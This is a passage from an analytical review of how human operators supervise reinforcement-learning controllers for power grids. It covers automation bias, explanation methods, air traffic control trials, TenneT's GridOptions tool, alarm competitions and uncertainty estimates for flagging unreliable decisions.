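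The suggestions came from two programs. An influence diagram, a network of causes, actions and outcomes built from expert knowledge, estimated what was wrong and picked the relevant step of the procedure. If that step required an exact setting, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve, an RL controller trained for that fault supplied the number. The influence diagram also produced a range of acceptable settings. If the RL controller's number fell outside that range, the panel showed only the range.

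This is a sensible safeguard against an unusual value from the RL controller. It would not help if the influence diagram misidentified the fault, because the diagram would then call up the wrong RL controller and check its output against the wrong range.

The group with AI suggestions reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately, saw fewer alarms and reported less workload. The plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups.

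Abbas and colleagues are inconsistent about situational awareness. They report in the abstract and conclusion that the AI suggestions improved it, but warn in the introduction of reduced awareness and over-reliance. The results support the warning. Participants with AI suggestions scored lower both on a questionnaire about their own awareness and on questions they answered during the task, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. The improvement appears only within the AI group, where participants who followed the RL controller's numbers more closely had better awareness. This cannot show that the advice helped them understand the plant, because participants who understood the plant may have been better at following the advice.

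Across both groups, people who faced more alarms scored higher on the questions during the task. The AI group had fewer alarms, so its lower scores may partly reflect that difference rather than less attentive operators.

The advice worked less well in the hardest scenario, when alarms flooded in and the reactor was at risk of overheating. The RL controller's recommended setting changed continually, and participants could not keep up with it while handling the alarms. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. Copying a constantly changing number onto a slider also gave them little chance to supervise or control the process. This is a milder form of the time condition from the Iberian blackout. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software act by itself in such situations or leaving the problem to people.

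The trial is weak evidence about automation bias because it included no deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the RL controller's setting as ideal and measured each participant's performance by distance from it. This is a fair measure when the advice is always good, but a participant who accepted all of it without thinking would have scored very well.

Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict, from the plant's readings and the participant's actions, who was about to fail. They report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm-flood scenario and propose using such predictions to decide when the software should offer to take over. The model's inputs include how many procedures a person opens and how often they use manual controls. An operator who rightly suspects the advice and is checking it might do more of both. Since no participant had a good reason to reject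 the advice, the model had no examples of justified checking to learn from.

In an earlier nuclear plant study, from 2012, Hsieh and others tested software that helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. These averages show that the software was useful, but this study, at least as Abbas and colleagues summarise it, also doesn't show what the students would have done if the software had picked the wrong procedure.

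### The people who ignored the advice

The formaldehyde experiment appears to be part of a larger trial in Turin and Dublin. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's design. Ninety-two volunteers formed four equal groups. The first had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance, and the second had paper procedures and prioritised alarms. The third had procedures on a screen, and the fourth also had the AI suggestions. The second group rated the support from its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did.

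During the sessions, many people in the AI group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in a second 2024 paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Several did not notice the AI's suggestions at first, and others followed them but skipped crucial steps. People who tried to use the procedures and the AI together sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI.

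This is nearly the opposite of automation bias. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff members, and had an hour of training. They had little time to build trust in the AI and had a familiar alternative next to it on the screen. Swissgrid's experienced operators also hardly used their advisory tool at first. Operators may therefore ignore a new system at first and rely on it too much later, although neither the Turin and Dublin trial nor the life-support experiments ran long enough to show that change in the same people.

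The people who stopped using the AI did so because it seemed to conflict with the procedure, not because they had found an error in it, so ignoring its advice should not count as good supervision. If the advice had been wrong, the same habit would have protected them only by luck. To tell judgement from habit, a trial has to include both right and wrong advice and measure how often people accept each.

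In the alarm-flood scenario, a supervisor told participants by telephone to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but according to Amazu and colleagues, none of them managed to do only that. An instruction to "always verify the controller's advice" would compete with the same alarms, and there is little reason to expect operators to follow it more reliably.

A grid company could test its own operators with wrong advice in a simulator, but it would need about 75 operators in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 5% at the usual significance level. It could not use fewer operators and give each one ten wrong recommendations, because only the first would test someone who had never seen the controller fail. The company might reasonably run the exercise anyway, since experiencing a first failure is the only thing in these experiments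 that clearly made people more careful.

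## Can explanations help an operator catch a bad decision?

Telling people to check a machine's advice does little to prevent automation bias, so many researchers have tried giving them the reasons for the advice.

An operator who receives a recommendation can ask why the controller chose it or what it will do to the grid. In the example of the town supplied by two lines, the controller's reason might be that no line was near its limit. The consequence is that if one line trips, the other will have to carry 160 MW. An operator who hears only the reason can be correctly informed and still not realize that the power plant should be running.

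*Solution space path planning* (2026), a paper on air traffic control, makes a similar distinction between operational and engineering transparency. Operational transparency gives people the facts they need to stay aware of the traffic and intervene in time, while engineering transparency concerns the algorithm itself.

### Five methods on two lines

Suppose the town's badly trained policy runs the plant only when a line carries more than 95 MW. Demand is 160 MW and each line carries 80 MW, so the plant stays off.

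Feature attribution measures how much each input influenced a decision. A simple version shuffles the recorded values of one input, feeds the altered states to the policy and measures how much its choices change. SHAP, a widely used method, averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) applies SHAP to an RL agent. For the town, either version would correctly show that the decision depended on the flow on the lines. It would show the same for a good policy that runs the plant whenever a line carries more than 50 MW, so it would not reveal that the bad policy's threshold is wrong.

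An engineer can also train a simpler program to imitate the policy and then read that program. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) did this in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, using a simulated grid with 14 substations. They trained a neural network to choose among 219 topology actions and recorded its choices whenever a line was above 85% of its limit. They then fitted the recordings with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The tree had 100 possible endings and took up to 18 tests to reach one.

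The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. But two actions dominated the network's choices, so a tree that chose only between those two might have scored nearly as well. The tree also mostly tested how equipment was connected, whereas the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded.

In 100 simulated runs of up to three weeks, the network kept the grid running to the end in 37 and the tree in 59. The tree was the better controller but a poor account of the network. Someone who read the tree to understand the network would be wrong about the network's top-ranked action in about one in five stressed states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest using the tree in place of the network, which avoids this problem because people can then read the rules in force.

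A faithful tree for the town would test only whether a line carries more than 95 MW. A grid engineer would probably notice that it contains nothing about losing a line. But a tree built with this method would include no examples of the town at 80%, because the researchers recorded only states above 85%.

A reward breakdown shows what the controller expects to gain from an action. Many RL methods estimate the total future reward of each action, written $Q(s,a)$. If engineers train a separate estimate $Q_i$ for each part of the reward, with weight $w_i$, the total is

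$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, give the weights for the three-part reward in *RL2Grid* as 1.0 for survival, 0.5 for line loading and 0.5 for cost. With these weights and otherwise invented values, the breakdown for one step in the town might look like this:

| Part of the reward | Plant off | Plant at 60 MW |
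|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spare line capacity | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cost | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The operator learns that the controller left the plant off to save money. The equal survival values suggest that the controller treats a trip as harmless, but a controller trained on realistic outages would also show nearly equal values, because trips are so rare. The breakdown would expose the problem clearly only if the reward included an N-1 penalty, like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues used. The operator could then see that the controller had chosen a lower cost despite two possible overloads.

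Operators may also want to know why the controller did not do something else, such as run the plant. One answer is the smallest change in the situation that would have made it do so, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If $D'$ is an imagined demand in megawatts, the calculation is

$$\text{minimise } |D' - 160| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(D') = \text{run the plant}.$$

The result is just over 190 MW, where the flow on each line passes 95 MW. An operator who knows that the town can safely import only 100 MW would see immediately that the policy is badly wrong. No other description of the policy shows the fault as clearly, but the operator has to ask for this one, and nothing on the screen prompts them to. Such tools will also take some time to reach the grid. Marzari and colleagues plan to develop counterfactual explanations for grid controllers, and cite a survey that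 found current methods for RL limited.

A simulation of consequences tests the proposed action without examining the policy. It applies the action to a model of the grid, calculates the flows, then removes each line in turn and recalculates them. In the town example, losing one line puts 160 MW on another rated at 100 MW. The operator can see this overload without noticing that something is missing or knowing how the controller works. The simulation has to include the loss of a line, because otherwise the decision would pass, as it would with the safety shield described earlier.

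### Do explanations make people check, or just agree?

The early experiments were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a large experiment in which 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In several previous studies, explanations had improved the decisions of people working with an AI, but the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often.

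Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People who saw the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations gave no significant improvement over showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. In a pilot with 50 people in each condition, this effect was weaker when the display also highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice, but overall accuracy did not improve.

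Buçinca and others (2021) tried "cognitive forcing", designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying the explanation. According to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, this reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A grid company that chose between displays by surveying its operators could easily pick the wrong one.

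Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers in easy mazes. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations, and fewer still when the explanations were easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more.

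This fits the earlier rule that a check is worth making when $p\,d\,L > c$. In the example of 200 decisions a week, a three-minute check was worthwhile only if an error took up more than 750 minutes of an operator's time. An explanation that shortens the check to 30 seconds lowers this threshold to 125 minutes. An explanation that only sounds convincing doesn't change $c$, but it lowers the operator's estimate of $p$ and so gives the operator a reason to check less.

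By this reasoning, a line's predicted flow shown next to its rating is a good explanation, because an operator can compare the two numbers in seconds. An operator has no quick way to tell whether a hundred input weights in a bar chart are right, so that chart is a poor explanation.

Results since then have been mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that text explanations barely improved people's ability to tell when to rely on an AI. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explaining an optimiser's suggestions improved people's performance and understanding, with no sign of over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

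### Diagnosing an RL agent that has failed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of counterfactual explanation for reinforcement learning agents. The agents learned to make coffee in a simple video game, using ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agents failed because they had never experienced such a change in training.

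The agents learned a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action, $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The researchers added a reverse model, $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, which works backwards from a desired result to the state that should have come before it. They used it to generate pictures of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

One group of 33 people watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. A second group of 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Both groups had to pick the cause from 16 combinations.

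| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| Average | 65% | 27% |

This is a large improvement, and people who saw the pictures took no longer to answer. But everyone already knew that the agent had failed and only had to find out why. An operator who sees 80 MW on each line has no failure to diagnose yet. The pictures also increased people's trust in the system, even though they had just watched it fail all four times.

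Singh and colleagues point out that the reverse model is limited in what it can show because it learned from the same experience as the agent. If no line ever tripped in the town's simulator, the policy would not have learned from a tripped line, and the reverse model would be unlikely to generate a picture of one.

### What trained air traffic controllers made of explanations

The closest trials with trained operators come from air traffic control, where people also have to judge proposed actions under time pressure.

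Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 working air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. When two aircraft were on a collision course, a program advised the person how to turn one of them. Some of the advice came from a reinforcement learning model, and some imitated earlier solutions by the same person or the whole group. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. A fuller one added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also gave reasons in text. Each person completed 18 runs, covering every combination of advice and display in two traffic situations.

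The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on people's responses, though the data leaned towards less favourable responses with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays helped people decide whether they agreed with the advice, by showing how far apart it would keep the aircraft. In one of the Italian situations, air traffic controllers with the fullest display left the advised distance unchanged if they usually kept a similar one, while those with other habits changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

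An explanation is useful if it helps people reject advice they have reason to dislike, even though it lowers the acceptance rate. The trial did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so it cannot show whether people would also have caught a dangerous error.

In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an optimisation program's solutions to 21 expert and student air traffic controllers. The first display showed only the solution, and the second added a heat map of safe and dangerous routes. The third was a storyboard with the steps in order, a less efficient alternative and the consequences of waiting.

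On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the plain solution easiest to understand, at 4.56 for easy conflicts, against 3.67 for the heat map and 3.56 for the storyboard. For hard conflicts, all three displays scored 3.44 on whether people understood why the program had proposed the solution. The extra material therefore made the display harder to read without improving people's sense of the reasons. (These averages are all whole numbers of ninths, so they probably come from nine people rather than all 21.)

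In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic controllers when they want an explanation. All eight wanted one for writing a report, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own view.

Requesting an explanation only when a decision looks wrong is reasonable for a busy operator but bad for supervision. An operator who sees two lines at 80% already agrees that the plant can stay off. The counterfactual answer of 190 MW would expose the error, but nobody would request it, just as nobody opened the right page of the contingency analysis in southern California in 2011. An explanation meant to correct a mistake that the operator and the controller share must therefore appear automatically.

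*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Air traffic controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic, one following written rules and the other using optimisation. The display marked the aircraft each program treated as relevant to a decision, and showed the optimiser's plans.

The air traffic controllers found specific mistakes. For instance, the rule-based program was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They could diagnose this because the display used a concept from their own work. They found the optimiser's plans useful but "a lot to interpret". Their trust depended mostly on whether the programs acted competently, and they often judged that the programs did not.

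The researchers had asked them to comment on the programs, and they had no traffic of their own to handle, so this was close to the best case for finding errors. The idea would still transfer well to the grid. A display could name the line loss that each of a learned controller's decisions protects against, and it would show a blank space next to the decision to leave the town's plant off.

### GridOptions: several plans and the case against each

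Most explanation tools give one answer and then justify it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI". An evaluative system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one, and leaves the choice to the person.

TenneT's GridOptions tool, which uses optimisation to find topology actions that relieve overloaded lines, is an example from a working control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. On the evening before each day, the full method works as follows:

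1. It quickly estimates the flows for every permitted configuration at every time step, both with everything in service and after each single loss.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within limits, preferring those that do so for the longest part of the day.
3. It searches for sequences of configurations that keep loads low and require little switching. It repeats the search with many different weights on these goals, because they conflict.
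4. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 that differ in which substations they use.
5. It recalculates the flows for those plans with the detailed simulator that the company already uses in operations.

Operators then see a table of plans that lists, for each hour, the highest line load, the highest load after a single loss, the number of substations to switch and the complexity of the resulting layout. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning levels. Operators can open any hour to see which loss would overload which line. The table also includes the default plan, with no special switching, so operators can see its weaknesses as easily as those of the alternatives. Relatively simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

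In the same format, the town's options would look like this (GridOptions itself does not yet propose changes to power plants):

| Plan | Highest load now | Highest load after one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant off | 80% | 160% |
| Plant at 60 MW | 50% | 100% |

The missing security is obvious here, and the operator doesn't need to suspect anything or ask a question to find it.

The tool as first deployed did less than the full method. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set each evening. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with the operators. Only the last step, a detailed simulation of the listed plans, ran daily. Plans that operators already know are probably much easier to supervise than a stream of new ones, but a fixed list gives up some of the benefit of searching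 for the best plan each day.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and none failed any. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
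|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The 90% task success score measures whether operators could find their way through the screens, not whether they made the right decisions. Three operators rated usability and workload, and the researchers chose two of them because they had done excellently on the tasks. A workload rating of zero from them, in a calm session, is weak evidence of how the tool would feel during a storm.

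The trust score may be the most reassuring of the four. Operators were positive about the tool's potential but neutral about relying on AI, which is a sensible attitude towards a new tool.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it is unknown whether a table of plans helps operators catch a bad one. TenneT could find out by hiding a flawed plan in a simulator exercise, but eight operators would give only a rough answer. If each operator had a 20% chance of missing the flaw, all eight would still catch it about 17% of the time.

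A learned controller could supply plans for such a table. The table could list the controller's three highest-rated actions, the option of doing nothing, and the operator's own idea, with the same simulation applied to each. This would suit advice given minutes or hours ahead, but it would not help when the controller acts by itself, because no one is choosing from the table. Operators would also need a way to enter their own ideas. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, notes that tools such as GridOptions still send advice in one direction only.

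### Is a simulation enough?

If a simulation exposes the missing precaution so easily, operators may not need to understand the policy at all. The same simulation can check a suggestion from a neural network, an optimiser or a colleague. Its result is in megawatts, and it doesn't depend on an imitation of the policy that may be wrong. People also trust experienced colleagues whose reasoning they can't fully reconstruct, as long as the results are good.

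The view is mostly right about a single proposed action and the events the model includes. It fails in three other situations, and understanding the policy helps in only some of them.

The grid model may be wrong. Suppose the town has a third, identical line that is out for repair, but the model shows it in service. In the simulation, a trip would then leave two lines carrying 80 MW each. Leaving the plant off would pass this test, although a real trip would put all 160 MW on one line. An explanation of the policy would not reveal the error, because the controller would have received the same wrong data. The remedy is better measurement. Forecasts cause a milder version of the same problem, and Viebahn and colleagues suggest retesting GridOptions plans later with real-time data.

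The dangerous event may also be missing from the list of simulated failures. The largest grid in *RL2Grid* has 186 lines, so checking the loss of each line alone takes 186 calculations, checking every pair takes 17,205, and checking every group of three takes more than a million. At a tenth of a second per calculation, the pairs would take about 29 minutes and the groups of three about 29 hours. Some events also involve physics that the search does not consider. The first version of GridOptions looks for plans with low line loads and little switching, and its developers list voltage and dynamic stability as possible later goals. A plan could score well on both current measures and still move a region closer to a cascade of rising voltage like the one that blacked out Spain.

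The third situation is a badly chosen reward. Suppose the town's controller learned from a reward for survival that had no term for cost. It might run the plant at 60 MW even on a mild day, when demand is 95 MW and one line could carry all of it. Every security check would pass, but the town would pay for plant output it did not need. Somebody would have to compare the controller's behaviour with what the company wants, and reading the reward would be the quickest way to find the missing term.

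A controller can earn a high reward and still behave unsafely along the way. In one of Dmitruka and Freivalds' simulated runs, the decision tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. They conclude that a real installation would still need contingency checks and hard limits on the actions the tree may take.

An operator who checks one action at a time also doesn't learn what the controller will do next. At 7:00, with a storm due at 8:30, a simulation can show that leaving the plant off is safe for the next five minutes, but whether the controller will start the plant by 7:30 depends on its policy. The company could test the policy in simulated storms, but it has to decide which storms to try. An explanation of the policy can help engineers choose, even if operators never see it. If a counterfactual analysis shows that the controller runs the plant only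 when demand is above 190 MW, engineers know to test demand between 100 and 190 MW, where the controller leaves the town exposed.

According to Fennedy and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for those who design and audit it. A grid company could likewise show its operators the simulated consequences of each decision, and have its engineers study the policy and reward before the controller is deployed and again whenever the grid or the software changes.

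## Can a controller warn operators when its decisions are unreliable?

Operators cannot study every decision a learned controller makes, and they rarely ask for an explanation of one that looks right, so it would help if the controller could flag the decisions most likely to go wrong. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, argue that operators could trust even an imperfect controller if they knew when to take over. They would also not have to watch it constantly, which people may be physiologically unable to do.

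### A competition with a price on alarms

The 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network contest tested this idea with 100 participants. Each entry controlled a grid of 36 substations over 24 separate simulated weeks, while an opponent program cut a line about once a day. At any five-minute step, an entry could raise an alarm and name one of three areas as the likely source of trouble.

An entry that raised alarms constantly would catch every failure but be useless, so the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to three. After three alarms in a row, an entry could not raise another for 16 hours.

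An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the grid failed. With less than 10 minutes left, an operator could not study the problem, and the organisers considered anything over an hour too unselective. An alarm $m$ minutes before a failure scored

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)F,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. A week without a failure scored 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

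If the grid failed at 15:00, an alarm at 14:25 for the right area would score 100 and one at 14:40 would score 40. An alarm at 14:55 would be too late, and the entry would get −200. (The published scores for individual failures fit a gentler formula that squares the fraction, which gives 64 at 14:40.)

This time window is too short for some remedies. The power plant in the town served by two lines needs an hour to start, so its operator would need the alarm more than an hour ahead, but an alarm that early would not count under these rules.

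### One useful alarm in seventeen

The two best entries each kept the grid running to the end in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. An entry with the same record but no alarms would have averaged zero on the alarm score. On the final leaderboard, the winner averaged about 52, the runner-up 31 and the fifth-placed entry −5.5.

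The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms identified the area where the trouble was, while random guessing would have averaged three.

Most alarms also came when no failure was near. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day and kept the grid running for about 132 days in total, so it raised roughly 83 alarms. Only five failures had a valid alarm, or about one for every 17 alarms raised. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the controller then avoided, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

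Even the well-timed alarms were partly luck. In two of the weeks, both entries raised their last alarm at about the right moment, but that alarm used up their budget, and Marot and colleagues think the entries would otherwise have raised another one later. In a third week, the runner-up used its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count.

Both entries based their alarms largely on overloads. The winner searched up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if no sequence of actions relieved the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more directly and used up its budget faster. Neither rule would have raised an alarm for the town with its plant off.

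Marot and colleagues also tested what a contingency check would add. They combined two alarm rules with two simple controllers and counted the valid alarms in 24 month-long scenarios that all ended in failure.

| Alarm rule | Controller that does nothing | Controller that simulates many actions |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and the grid is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, or a simulated line loss would cause an overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

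The contingency check helped the idle controller, which takes no action, much more than the capable one. The capable controller solves the simple problems that make the idle one fail, and its own failures occur in the complicated cases that remain. Improving a controller may therefore make its remaining failures harder to predict.

No operators took part in the competition. An alarm only lowered a number in the simulator, so the results do not show whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have saved the grid.

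### From alarms to alerts

The 2022 edition concentrated on running a grid with 40% wind and solar power (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Warnings returned in a different form in 2023. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a company that took part, describes an "assistant track" in which entries had to raise an alert if they might be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour.

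Artelys reports that its own entry won, with an assistant score of 61.13 against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The second-placed entry had a slightly better operating score and a much better renewable energy score, so Artelys won because of its alerts.

The 2023 task is closer to what an operator needs. The 2021 rules rewarded entries for predicting when the grid would fail, which is often impossible if the failure follows a random line cut. The 2023 alert concerns what would happen if a line were lost, much like N-1 security. In the town example, a correct alert would appear while both lines carry 80 MW, before anything has gone wrong.

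RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a default reward for training controllers on this task, although the official score may have used other values. After a line cut, a controller that had raised no alert gets 1 point if the grid survives the next hour and −10 if it fails. A controller that had raised an alert gets −1 if the grid survives and 2 if it fails. If $p$ is the chance of failure after the cut, an alert is worthwhile when

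$$2p-(1-p) > -10p+(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{7}.$$

At that threshold, the reward allows six needless alerts for every useful one. Alerts also carry no penalty as long as no line is cut, so a controller could keep one on for days. That may be correct if the danger lasts for days, but operators tend to stop paying attention to an alert that is always on.

### Predicting failure from past failures

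Engineers can also train a second program to predict when the controller will fail. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, ran three controllers on a simulated grid of 118 substations and collected almost 40,000 failures. Their best model, a large set of decision trees, told failure from survival 87% of the time. It was much less certain further ahead, giving survival an average probability of 38% for states 25 minutes before a failure.

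Half of the test cases were failures, so the model's accuracy on them overstates how reliable its warnings would be when failures are rare. Suppose it examined 1,000 states, 10 of which led to failure, and classified 87% of each group correctly. It would flag about nine of the 10, but also about 129 of the other 990, so only 6% of its warnings would be right. This estimate may be too low, because Lehna and colleagues took their survival cases from heavily loaded moments, which are harder to classify than lightly loaded ones.

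The method depends on future failures resembling the recorded ones. A simulator can produce thousands of failures to learn from, but a real grid has very few. Some failures leave no time for a warning. About 4,000 of the failures in the study came from the loss of one line, which brought down the grid within 15 minutes.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar states

Another sign of unreliability is disagreement among several models trained for the same task. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains several networks to estimate the future reward of an action on a simulated local grid. They should give similar estimates for situations that training covered well and different ones elsewhere. If model $m$ of $M$ estimates $Q_m$ and the average is $\bar Q$, a simple measure of disagreement is

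$$U=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(Q_m-\bar Q)^2.$$

Zhang's version compares whole distributions of possible rewards. This separates disagreement, which more training data could reduce, from ordinary randomness from things such as passing clouds. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over.

Zhang collects states outside the training data where the policy does clearly worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of them, such as 95%. This limits how many of the known bad cases are missed, but not how many good decisions trigger the optimiser.

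The method assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong. If no line ever tripped in the town's simulator, every model would have learned the same mistake, and $U$ would be close to zero. The optimiser would not help either, because its limits do not cover the loss of a line.

A program can also measure how far the current state is from the training data. This assumes that dangerous states look unusual, and with thousands of readings, a single abnormal one can barely change the distance. Each observation in Lehna and colleagues' grid has 4,295 variables. If these were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary states would typically be about 93 units apart, give or take 1. A single reading five standard deviations from normal would increase that distance by only about 0.13.

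Real readings are closely related, so the problem is less extreme, but Zhang cites it as a reason to doubt distance-based methods. These methods would miss the town's problem anyway, because 160 MW of demand on an ordinary day is not unusual.

### Intervals with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a grid company has 99 past forecasts of the town's demand, and the 90th smallest error is 12 MW. The next demand will then be within 12 MW of its forecast with a probability of at least 90%. If the forecast is 95 MW, the interval runs from 83 to 107 MW. One line can carry only 100 MW, so the controller should issue a warning even though the forecast itself looks safe. With $n$ past cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

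$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing the control policy may break this assumption, because a new policy can change the errors that follow. Retraining a controller could therefore invalidate its intervals, and so could an outside change such as Swissgrid's new pricing rule.

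A change in the data can make uncertainty estimates much less reliable, and the size of the effect can be hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks on supply-chain data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the predicted set of outcomes included the true one fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected the change in the data for all eight tasks, but were little help in identifying which tasks would have the largest drops.

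Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all cases. If storms make up 1% of cases, a 90% interval could be right in 91% of the other cases and never during a storm. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in 1,000 for major storms would also require records of at least 999 of them, which no company has.

Checking current cases reduces this dependence on the past. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies programs that use a quick estimate to decide which line outages need a full calculation. Its method audits these decisions with full power-flow calculations during operation and uses the results to limit the rate of missed overloads in each time window, however much conditions have changed.

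If a company checks 299 randomly chosen line losses that the quick estimate dismissed and finds them all harmless, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed losses are dangerous. This works because the company can use a grid simulation to check whether each loss is harmless, at least for the dangers the simulation includes.

### Fifty-eight warnings, eight of them real

Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions and 10 of them are bad. A warning system flags 80% of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces 8 real warnings and about 50 false ones, so about one warning in seven is real. In general, if a share $b$ of decisions is bad, the system catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of warnings that are real is

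$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}.$$

| Bad decisions per 1,000 | Good decisions wrongly flagged | Total warnings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 58 | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 89% |
| 1 | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 44% |

Catching all the bad decisions instead of 80% would raise the share in the first row only from 14% to 17%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. The table also shows that the same warning system becomes less credible as the controller improves, because there are fewer bad decisions to find. The competition winner raised roughly 78 unhelpful alarms over about 38,000 steps, a false alarm rate of only 0.2%, but only about one in 17 of its alarms was useful.

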